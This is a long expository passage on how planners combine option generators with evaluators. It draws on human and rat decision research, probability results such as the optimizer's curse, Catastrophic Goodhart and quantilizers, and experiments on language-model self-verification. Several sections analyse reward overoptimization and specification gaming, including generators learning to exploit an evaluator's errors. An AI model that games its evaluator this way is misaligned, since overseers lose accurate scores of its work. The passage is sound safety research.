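Both simulations give the agent correct context-specific values. In the simulation by Morris and colleagues, the value the agent works out always equals the reward it then receives. The simulations therefore explain why a planner with an accurate evaluator should use it sparingly. Neither covers the case where the evaluator is wrong about some options, which is the difficulty with learned evaluators.

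### What else brings an option to mind

Skilled players also benefit from a good generator. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked chess players which moves came to mind in a position, and found that the first moves they thought of were far better than legal moves picked at random. A player whose first idea is usually sound can get by with checking one or two moves. But chess players learn from thousands of games with clear results, and few people get feedback that good on their choices of holiday or career.

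Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research on planning, causal reasoning, language and moral judgment. They concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They suggested that this bias exists mainly because it helps people make decisions, and that it carries over into other kinds of thinking.

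However, general value is hard to define for many kinds of things. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, give the example of crimes. Murder probably comes to mind before jaywalking, although jaywalking is much less bad. They propose that people search by whichever features are relevant to the category, and that value is only one of them.

Their test covered seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs and vegetables. One group of people listed members of each category. A second group compared pairs of members, which gave the researchers a set of features, and a third rated how well each feature described each member. A fourth group had 30 seconds to list members with a particular feature, such as zoo animals with large feet for their body size. The researchers used the speed and number of these answers to measure how readily people think in terms of that feature.

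Features that made this listing easy also tended to predict which members had come to the first group's minds. The correlation across all categories was 0.61, ranging from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants. For zoo animals, some of the predictive features were unrelated to value, such as being active by day, and one, danger, was contrary to value. On this view, liking matters so much for dinner because it is usually the most useful thing to know about a food.

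The follow-up, *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces* (Mills and Phillips, 2023), added a decision task, since naming zoo animals involves no decision. According to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), participants imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, striking and dangerous animals still came to mind first, and participants then chose a cute one. The dinners showed the same pattern. A machine that copied it would need information about which features matter for each kind of plan, so a single stored score for each action would not be enough.

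### Judgment inside the generator

Generating options and evaluating them are harder to separate in people than in theory. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that having options is different from listing everything one could do, such as standing on one's head or buying seven cans of tomatoes. The options people think of already carry what Kalis et al. call an "evaluative load", which consists partly of the feeling attached to an action and partly of its usefulness for a goal. For example, running ten kilometres in cold rain is unpleasant but may serve a goal well.

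The experiments support the idea that generating options is not separate from valuing them. How well a food fit the situation had a small effect on whether it came to mind, and the best model of the word task used a rough estimate of current value when drawing options. Morris and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with damage to a brain region that stores values had difficulty coming up with options. If generating and valuing were separate, the damage should have impaired only the patients' ability to choose among options.

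This matters when training an evaluator on human choices. The errand evaluator learned from pairs of plans that people had thought of and written down. Nobody recorded rejecting a walk along the motorway, because people's sound judgment about motorways kept the idea from coming up. The evaluator therefore has no example from which to learn that judgment, and the gap would show only with a generator that proposes such routes.

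The human evaluators in these studies also had an easy task, because they judged about four candidates at a time and those candidates came from a generator that favours what has usually worked. No experiment in the series used a generator designed to produce dinners that sound good but taste awful. The results therefore give no reason to think that a machine evaluator would be reliable against a generator that has learned what scores well.

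Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, argues more generally that Kalis and colleagues explain what option generation is but not how anyone does it, and that naming a process can create the illusion of understanding it. He recommends building explicit models that could turn out to be wrong. The same caution applies to "generator" and "evaluator", which name parts of a program and may not correspond to separate parts of a mind.

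One experiment separates producing arguments from evaluating them fairly cleanly. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people solve reasoning problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one of these was their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong.

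The same person, with the same knowledge, can produce a bad argument and then recognise that it is bad when it seems to be someone else's. This is good evidence that how well people judge arguments can differ from how well they produce them, and it supports giving a planner a separate evaluation step even when one model does both jobs. The improvement was only partial, since people also rejected some of their own valid arguments. The result also concerns only logic problems with a correct answer, and it excludes everyone who realised the argument was their own.

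### Rats at a junction

Rats cannot report what came to mind, but they sometimes look as if they are weighing options. At a junction in a maze, a rat may stop and turn its head towards one path and then the other before it moves. Psychologists have called this vicarious trial and error since the 1930s. It is common early in learning, fades as the rat gets to know the maze, and can return when the experimenter moves the food.

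Brain recordings suggest what may happen during the pause. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains "place cells", which normally fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In an experiment by Johnson and Redish (2007), summarised in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012), rats ran through a maze with several T-junctions. At the junction where a mistake had the worst consequences, cells for places ahead of the rat fired in sequence along the alternative routes while it stood looking. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) add in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* that researchers can measure signs of expected reward at the same time in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation.

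This looks a lot like a planner that predicts where each candidate leads and then judges the prediction. But the recordings are correlational, so the sweeps might guide the choice or merely accompany looking down a path.

Other recordings show that brain activity can carry information about a choice before the animal acts on it. According to *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, activity in both regions predicted an animal's route well above chance, even on the stretch of track that all routes shared. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* reports that many of the hippocampal cells active while a rat waited in the start box corresponded to the paths it later took. Neither finding establishes what caused the choice, because a decision made elsewhere in the brain could produce the same activity.

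Damaging the hippocampus is a more direct test. Bett and colleagues trained rats on a maze with four goal boxes, one of which held accessible food. Once a rat found the food, the food stayed in that box for nine more trials and then moved. Six rats then had surgery that destroyed on average 60 per cent of the hippocampal cell layers, and five had a sham operation. Afterwards the rats had to jump a small gap to reach each box, so a wrong choice took more effort.

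The damaged rats visited more wrong boxes than the sham-operated rats before finding the food, and they kept making more errors after finding it. The two groups looked back and forth about equally often overall. The sham-operated rats did so more while they were still searching than once they knew where the food was, but the damaged rats showed no significant difference between the two periods. With groups this small, a significant difference in one group and none in the other is fairly weak evidence that the groups differ.

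The same rats also learned to choose between a black and a white curtain, a task that does not require a map of the surroundings. Hippocampal damage affected neither their learning nor their pauses on this task. Adding a third, grey curtain made both groups pause more and choose less accurately. So a rat can look from side to side without an intact hippocampus, and looking alone does not prove that it is comparing imagined futures. Rats may need the hippocampus to work out where to go during the pause.

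Researchers disagree about what the pause is for. If it serves to compare values, it should be longest when the options are hard to tell apart. If it serves to change behaviour flexibly, it should appear when an old routine stops working. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the animal treats looking ahead as an action with its own worth, which they calculate as

value of a plan = expected reward + expected gain in information.

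The plan "look first, then go right" delays the food but may reveal that right is the wrong way. As intended, the simulated rat looked ahead in the early trials, stopped once it knew the maze, and started again when the food moved, as real rats do. This match shows that the explanation could work, but the other two explanations might reproduce the pattern too.

People pause in much the same way. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues (2021) had people move around a virtual track with a screen at each corner. Each screen offered a short video, such as one of kittens, after a wait of at least several seconds, and people could accept or walk on. They took longer to decide, and were more likely to stop or turn back and forth, when the wait was close to the longest they would usually accept for that kind of video.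 This fits the idea that pauses are used to compare options of similar value. Huynh and colleagues also cite work with mice in which more of this behaviour was associated with a greater chance of skipping a poor offer.

### Models of planning several steps ahead

Planning often means choosing a first step because of where it leads several steps later, whereas choosing a dinner is a single decision and a rat at a junction has only two or three paths to choose from. People cannot list everything they considered while planning, so researchers have built models of the search and fitted them to people's behavior.

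Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. In their model, a player scores a position by adding weighted features, such as pieces near the centre or three in a row with the fourth square open. The player explores the most promising lines of play first, drops moves that score poorly, and sometimes overlooks a feature. The researchers chose the features and fitted the weights to each player's moves, so the modelled evaluator is partly hand-built and partly learned.

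They fitted the model to players' moves, and it also predicted how long players took and where they looked. By its estimates, stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. These results make it plausible that people combine a rough score with a selective search. However, the game's rules define every legal move, so generating options requires little invention, whereas an errand planner has no such list.

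Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning*, used clicks to make part of people's search visible. Participants planned a route through a network of locations with hidden rewards, and could click on a location to reveal its reward for a small fee. Each click stood for one act of thinking ahead. The researchers worked out the best clicking strategy for each type of network, given the fee, and compared it with what people did.

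Exploring the most promising route first is close to the best strategy in some networks and a poor one in others, and people adapted their planning accordingly. The model of optimal planning described their behavior better than any single rule of thumb, though they departed from it in systematic ways. But a click always revealed the true reward, whereas a person who imagines a future can be wrong about it. The experiment therefore tests how people decide what to evaluate when every evaluation is correct.

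People also have to discover good planning strategies. In *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, He and Lieder (2025) analysed a clicking task that rewarded an unusual strategy. Less than 1 per cent of participants used it on the first trial and about 29 per cent after 120 trials. The paper's models were based on the assumption that people learn which acts of thinking are worthwhile, much as they learn which actions are. Even after being fitted to each person's clicks, the models discovered the strategy more slowly than people did.

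He and Lieder then added three mechanisms to the models: an internal reward for finding useful information, an individual liking or dislike for mental effort, and an estimate after each step of what the current plan would earn if planning stopped there. For about 70 per cent of participants, at least one extended model fitted better than the plain one. People clearly learn how to plan from experience, but none of the additions fully accounted for how they do it.

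The people this version described best, who habitually estimated their current plan's worth, scored lower than the rest. They averaged 0.43 clicks per trial, while the best strategy needed about 1.67. They were judging their plans before they had looked at enough of the network to know what the plans were worth.

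## What mathematics says about choosing with an imperfect evaluator

In the simulations of human choice, a planner that evaluated an option always got its value right. We can drop that assumption and use probability theory to work out what happens when the evaluator makes mistakes, given how often it makes them and how large they are.

It helps to begin with an evaluator that makes none. If each candidate has probability p of being good, independently of the others, the chance that n candidates include at least one good one is

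1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1, the chance that at least one candidate succeeds is 65 per cent with 10 candidates, 90 per cent with 22 and 99 per cent with 44. A planner can therefore be excellent even if its generator fails nine times out of ten, as long as its evaluator can always tell successes from failures. A proof checker comes close to this accuracy, but an evaluator of errand plans does not.

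### Drawing until something passes

Now let the evaluator accept good plans with probability t and bad ones with probability f, and let the planner keep drawing until a plan passes. On any single draw, the chance of getting a good plan that passes is pt, and the chance of getting a bad plan that passes is (1 − p)f. The share of accepted plans that are good is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, this share is 50 per cent if f is 0.1 and 91 per cent if f is 0.01. It does not depend on the number of draws, because after each rejection the planner starts again with the same generator and evaluator. Extra draws make it more likely that some plan will pass, but a plan that passes on the fiftieth draw is no more likely to be good than one that passes on the first.

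The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted plan is good are the generator's odds multiplied by t/f. Here the generator's odds are 1 to 9, so an evaluator with t/f = 9 only raises them to even. Reaching 99 per cent would require a ratio of 891, so an evaluator with t = 0.9 could wrongly accept only about one bad plan in a thousand. If f is zero, every accepted plan is good however small t is, and a low t only makes the search take longer. A worse generator also needs a better evaluator. When p drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the evaluator that gave 91 per cent gives only 48 per cent.

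Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, applied this reasoning to language models that write short programs. Their evaluators were unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the outputs. They then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned fractions into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first tests and fail the larger set, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts of their own.

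The formula describes a single task. Across many tasks of mixed difficulty, plans that pass on later draws are more likely to be wrong, because the easy tasks are soon finished and the later passes come mostly from hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In their model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

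With these values, 84 per cent of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. The share falls to 58 per cent for programs that first pass on the second attempt and 42 per cent for those that first pass on the third. A single attempt at each of 100 tasks yields 56 correct programs and 11 incorrect ones that pass, leaving 33 tasks without a passing program. Unlimited attempts yield 72 correct programs and 28 incorrect ones. If an incorrect program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the planner should stop after two attempts.

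In the experiments, when the penalty for an incorrect program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. For some models, though, incorrect programs became more common only slowly as attempts increased, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for this difference between models.

### The optimizer's curse

Many evaluators score each plan instead of passing or failing it, and the planner takes the plan with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this score will usually be too high, even if the evaluator has no bias, because the chosen plan's error probably happened to be favourable. Suppose that three plans are all worth 0, and that each score is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85.

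In this case the options are equally good, so the choice does no harm, though the planner is still disappointed. When the options differ, the disappointment shrinks but some choices are wrong. In their 2007 correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced values. At a spacing of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the planner picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At a spacing of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. The original paper gave the expected disappointment at a spacing of 1 as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

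The effect is larger when the generator produces many plans of varying quality. Suppose each plan has a true value V and the evaluator adds an independent error X, so that the score is U = V + X. Both V and X are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so U has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. Since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of the winning score on average, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.77.

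This is still much better than picking a plan at random, which would give 0, but worse than the 2.51 a perfect evaluator would give. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the winning score rises to 7.93 and the true value falls to 0.79. So if one evaluator gives its top plan a score of 3.55 and another gives its top plan 7.93, the second may well be the worse evaluator.

Adding candidates keeps helping in this model. With 1,000 candidates, the winner has an average score of 4.58 and an average value of 2.29. The gap between score and value grows without limit, but the average value never falls, so the curse alone cannot explain a planner whose plans get worse as it searches more.

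Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every score before comparing them, using Bayesian statistics. In the abstract of *The optimizer’s curse* they call this "disciplined skepticism". Each score moves towards the average value of plans in general, and it moves further when the evaluator is less reliable. For plans that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted score is

U × 1 / (1 + σ²),

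where σ is the standard deviation of the error. If σ is the same for every plan, the adjustment halves or quarters all the scores together. The planner then has an honest expectation but makes the same choice as before.

The adjustment can change the choice when the evaluator is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose an ordinary errand route scores 2, with σ = 1, and a strange one scores 3, with σ = 2 because the evaluator has no data on routes like it. The adjusted scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the planner chooses the ordinary route. The planner needs an estimate of how unreliable the evaluator is about strange plans, which is hard to learn from a record of ordinary ones.

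### When a few errors are very large

If no score is ever wrong by more than ε, the highest-scoring plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, however many candidates there are. This is because the evaluator can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) proves the corresponding result for an agent that acts indefinitely and gives each step γ times the weight of the one before. The agent's loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε when γ is 0.99.

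This guarantee requires a limit on the evaluator's error for every plan the generator might produce, so a low average error is not enough. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit on the loss from best-of-n that grows with the evaluator's largest error. It also studies a softer version, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. The softer version has the better guarantee when the evaluator's errors are bad enough to cause overoptimization, and it reduced the damage in an experiment with a weak reward model.

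For evaluators without such a limit, the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Normal errors become rare very quickly. Others are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax). The sizes of financial gains and losses follow a similar pattern. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

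A small change to the earlier example shows how this affects a planner. Suppose one plan in a thousand, good or bad, contains something that adds 20 points to its score. With 10 candidates, this hardly matters. With 100, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the pool contains such a plan, which then wins regardless of quality, and the average value of the winner drops from 1.77 to about 1.6. With 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent and the average value is about 1.0, compared with 2.29 without these errors, so the planner does worse on average with 1,000 candidates than with 100.

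Here every large error is the same size, so a planner with enough candidates would eventually find several plans with that error and could choose the best of them. This fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because there is always a larger error to find. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all plans as the threshold rises. With a high enough threshold, the planner chooses plans that score very well but are on average almost no better than plans chosen at random. If instead the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the average value rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

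Whether an evaluator's errors are independent of a plan's true value matters as much as how heavy-tailed they are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality and none of its errors are heavy-tailed. True values have a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, but for middling plans, with values between −1 and 1, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Among plans that score above 5, overrated middling plans outnumber excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to 1. As the threshold rises, the average value of the plans that pass approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a plan near the top of the middling range needs a slightly smaller error to qualify. This correction doesn't undermine their point, since even a very strict threshold can't raise the average much above 1.

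They also checked two existing reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts made up of random fragments or written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Because sampling seldom turns up rare extremes, they also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a generator would have had to change a great deal to produce it even occasionally. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

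### How far selection moves the generator

Selection changes which plans come out of a planner, and Kullback-Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how much. If the original generator produces plan x with probability Q(x) and the new or filtered one produces it with probability P(x), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

with natural logarithms. It is 0 when nothing has changed. It becomes large when P often produces plans that were very rare under Q. If a generator that used to choose hilly and flat routes equally often now always chooses flat ones, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69.

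For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank all plans by score from 0 to 1, so that the original generator's ranks are spread evenly. The highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u, and putting this into the definition gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.19 for two candidates, 1.40 for ten, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand, so multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only about 2.3 once n is large. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper limit, although many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that no two candidates are the same. A generator that can produce only two routes, one hilly and one flat, can never move further than 0.69, although the formula gives 3.62 for a hundred candidates. The formula is close to exact when each plan is so improbable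 that n draws are unlikely to repeat one, which is often true of long texts.

When developers train a generator against a learned evaluator, they penalize divergence from the original generator. The generator is trained to maximize its average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers expect the evaluator to be reasonably accurate on plans like those it learned from, so they try to keep the generator's plans close to those.

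Again, whether this works depends on the evaluator's errors. Suppose that one in a million of the original generator's plans contains something that triggers a score of 10,000. A new generator that produces such plans 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 100 points in average score. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.08, less than half the limit for best-of-2. Yet 99 in 100 of its plans are as good as before, and the other is probably no better. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average score by at most 0.4.

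Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the original generator's scores are heavy-tailed, some generator has an average score as high as one likes and a divergence from the original as close to 0 as one likes. The theorem shows only that such a generator exists, and they think ordinary training would more often increase the score and the divergence together. Capping the scores rules this problem out but can create another. For example, if a share-trading program gets the same capped penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, the scores don't discourage the ruinous loss any more than the large one.

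Kwa and colleagues show that when the evaluator's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty for diverging from the original generator makes true value rise without limit. But errors are seldom independent of true value. In the errand example, suppose the original generator writes "easy walk" in one description out of five. A generator that always writes it, and changes nothing else, has a divergence of log 5, or 1.6, about the same as best-of-12. Finding much flatter routes could produce the same divergence. The penalty is the same for both changes because it measures only distance from the original generator, not where the evaluator is wrong.

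### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the quantilizer, a planner whose guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

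The guarantee holds because the top fraction has total probability q, so scaling it up to 1 multiplies the probability of each action in it by at most 1/q. Actions that were rare in the trusted distribution therefore stay fairly rare, and the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely sound even if nobody has inspected any of them.

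A smaller q gives higher scores and a weaker guarantee. The table continues the example with normally distributed values and errors. It adds a harm that the evaluator misses entirely and that averages 0.01 per plan in the trusted distribution.

| q | Average value, before hidden harm | Highest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.1 | 1.14 |
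| 0.01 | 1.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 10 | −7.62 |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth improves the plans by about half but allows ten times the harm. Of these choices, q = 0.1 is the best, but that depends on the harm figure of 0.01, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate such a figure. Quantilizing also limits performance when the best plans are rare. If the trusted distribution produces a brilliant plan once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it at most once in 100,000.

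Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because drawing n plans makes any given plan at most n times as likely to appear as drawing one. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but its average value is 1.77 instead of the quantilizer's 1.88. Both methods limit harm to a multiple of the generator's own average harm, so the guarantee is weak if that harm is already large. This may be the case for a generator that has already trained against the evaluator, since it may often produce overrated plans.

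According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee requires that the score mostly errs by overrating actions, and that hidden harms are small on average in the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* justifies the second condition by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. If the score can also miss large benefits, those benefits can offset the harms in the average. The trusted distribution can then look safe overall even when all the harms lie in its top fraction, and only imitating the whole distribution has a guarantee.

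Carey also tested quantilizers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, where an agent could score well by doing the wrong thing. The hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize that reward fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and it assumes that the quantilizer has the trusted distribution itself. The quantilizer instead had 380 recorded games, and the top tenth of those gave it only 38 to learn from.

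A quantilizer that chooses each step separately becomes less constrained as plans get longer. With q = 0.1, it can make a ten-step sequence up to 10^10 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, which is too loose a limit to be useful. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but the trusted distribution then has to contain good whole plans.

### Why the results also cover hand-built rules

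These proofs apply to scores from any source, whether a trained network or a formula such as "100 minus minutes", because they use only the true value of a plan, the score it receives and the probability that the generator produces it. The evaluators in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments were tests written by people, and Carey's misleading scores were simple formulas. Smith and Winkler wrote about estimates by professional decision analysts.

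Hand-built and learned evaluators can still differ in the quantities that go into the theorems. A hand-built formula might have a larger σ because it leaves out things like hills, but a smaller chance of an enormous error because its few terms have known ranges. A learned evaluator might be more accurate on most plans and badly wrong on a few. The theorems show how much each kind of error matters, but we have to measure an evaluator to find out which errors it makes.

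The measurements of t and f have to come from plans like those the evaluator will judge in use. The acceptance formula treats both as constants, which is reasonable if the generator doesn't learn from the evaluator's verdicts. A generator that does learn from them will tend to produce bad plans that pass, and f will rise. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways in which selecting on an imperfect score can fail, and suggests that they tend to appear one after another as selection gets stronger. The first is the optimizer's curse. The last, in which something in the system exploits the score, is the hardest to detect in weak tests because it may appear only when the search is powerful.

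*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states this as a theorem for generators trained against a learned judge that is first recalibrated with some true labels. The loss compared with training on the truth depends on how accurate the recalibrated judge is on the labelled examples and how well those examples cover the outputs that training will move the generator towards. The measure of poor coverage can be unlimited if the trained generator often produces outputs of a kind that was rarely labelled. Testing a formula has the same weakness, since testing "100 minus minutes" only on ordinary walks would not reveal the loophole of staying at home.

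## Controlled tests of AI planners with different evaluators

The acceptance formula gives the accuracy an evaluator needs, but the accuracy of real evaluators has to be measured. Many designers expect them to be good enough, because judging a plan usually seems easier than producing one. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that evaluation is easier than generation for many kinds of task, and that people can therefore supervise AI systems whose work they could not do themselves. For example, a buyer can compare two phones without being able to build either. A formal counterpart in computer science is NP, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, though nobody knows a quick way to find solutions to the hardest ones.

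John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that judging a solution is not, in general, easier than generating one. Problems in NP are defined by having solutions that can be checked quickly, so they are no evidence about other problems. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Everyday plans can also be harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a short cut through the park, but finding out whether the gate is open on Sundays takes a phone call.

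Whether a learned evaluator can replace a hand-built scoring rule probably depends on what it has to judge. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes facts, which a model may recognise without being able to recall them; computations, where checking can take less work than solving; and matters of taste, where people recognise quality they could not produce. An errand plan involves all three. The pharmacy's opening hours are a fact, the total walking time is a computation, and the pleasantness of the walk is a matter of taste. The measurements below cover facts and computations, which have right answers to compare with.

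### Measuring the gap between judging and producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a language model gains by filtering its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers that pass − accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, then accepts 50 of the 100, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40 per cent for all the answers to 60 per cent for the accepted ones, a gap of 20 points. This gap is not the same as the difference between how often the model judges correctly and how often it answers correctly.

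The researchers drew 128 answers to each question from each model and had the same model judge each answer once. The models had not yet been trained to act as assistants. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their answers, although they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models gained consistently when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The gain, as a share of the possible improvement, rose with the amount of computation used to train the model.

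Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. A more capable judge increased the gain, and a more capable generator reduced it, because the generator's mistakes were harder to spot. A planner whose generator improves may therefore need a better evaluator to keep the same benefit.

On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 percentage point for every model and sometimes negative. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly but could barely distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact cannot use it to check an answer.

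Their results for Sudoku are more surprising, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9 to 26 per cent, but the three smaller versions gained nothing. So a particular model may be unable to check solutions even when checking them is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many examples of checked mathematics during training but few of checked Sudoku.

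The gain also shrinks when the process is repeated. When Song and colleagues trained models on the mathematics answers that passed the filter and then repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many attempts, which suggests that the filter had removed some rare correct answers. In a separate test, the evaluator compared pairs of answers in a knock-out tournament, and each round generally added less than the one before. The wrong answers that survive to a late round are the ones the evaluator overrates.

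Davidson and colleagues found a much larger gap for facts. They trained eight language models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and recognition lasted longer when training moved on to other subjects. After training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked for it, but they also accepted the old one when asked to check it. An errand evaluator trained this way might approve a visit to the pharmacy at either its old or its new opening time.

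The experimenters then tested commercial models on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When given proposed scores to judge, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model would accept only the correct score in about 70 per cent of cases, only the incorrect one in about 2 per cent, and both or neither in the rest.

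This seems to contradict the result for trivia. Part of the difference is that random guessing gives the right verdict half the time but almost never gives the right basketball score. The rest is probably because Song and colleagues' models judged mistakes they had just made, whereas GPT 5.4 judged mistakes that the experimenters supplied. A model that gives the wrong score for a game, such as 98–94, will probably confirm it when asked, but it may well reject a score that it has never associated with the game.

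Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a particular song had held a particular position on the pop charts in a given week. Both models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A planner's evaluator mostly has to reject the generator's mistakes, which tend to be plausible. Tests that use errors the testers made up may therefore overstate the evaluator's accuracy.

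### How accurate an evaluator has to be for search to pay

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* tested different evaluators with the same generator, CodeLlama-13B, a model that writes programs. The generator wrote database queries or short programs to solve school mathematics problems, and the planner used the evaluator in one of three ways. Re-ranking, another name for best-of-n, picked the highest-scoring of five programs. In iterative correction, the generator revised its best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search built a program piece by piece. To score each new piece, it had the generator complete the program several times and took the highest score among the completions.

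The experimenters controlled the evaluator's accuracy by adding errors to one that had access to the right answer. It gave a program the correct score with a chosen probability and otherwise reversed the score, for example from 1 to 0.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. On database queries, all three methods needed an evaluator accuracy of about 80 per cent to beat the generator's single most likely answer. Tree search did worse than the other methods up to 80 per cent accuracy and overtook them at about 90 per cent. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect, and even then the benefit was moderate. On the easier of two sets of database questions, with a perfect evaluator, re-ranking got 71 per cent right and the other two methods got 76 per cent. On the mathematics problems, the differences between methods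 were small enough to be due to chance.

Tree search probably needs such an accurate evaluator because it uses many evaluations and keeps the highest-scoring candidate each time, so wrong programs have many chances to score well by mistake.

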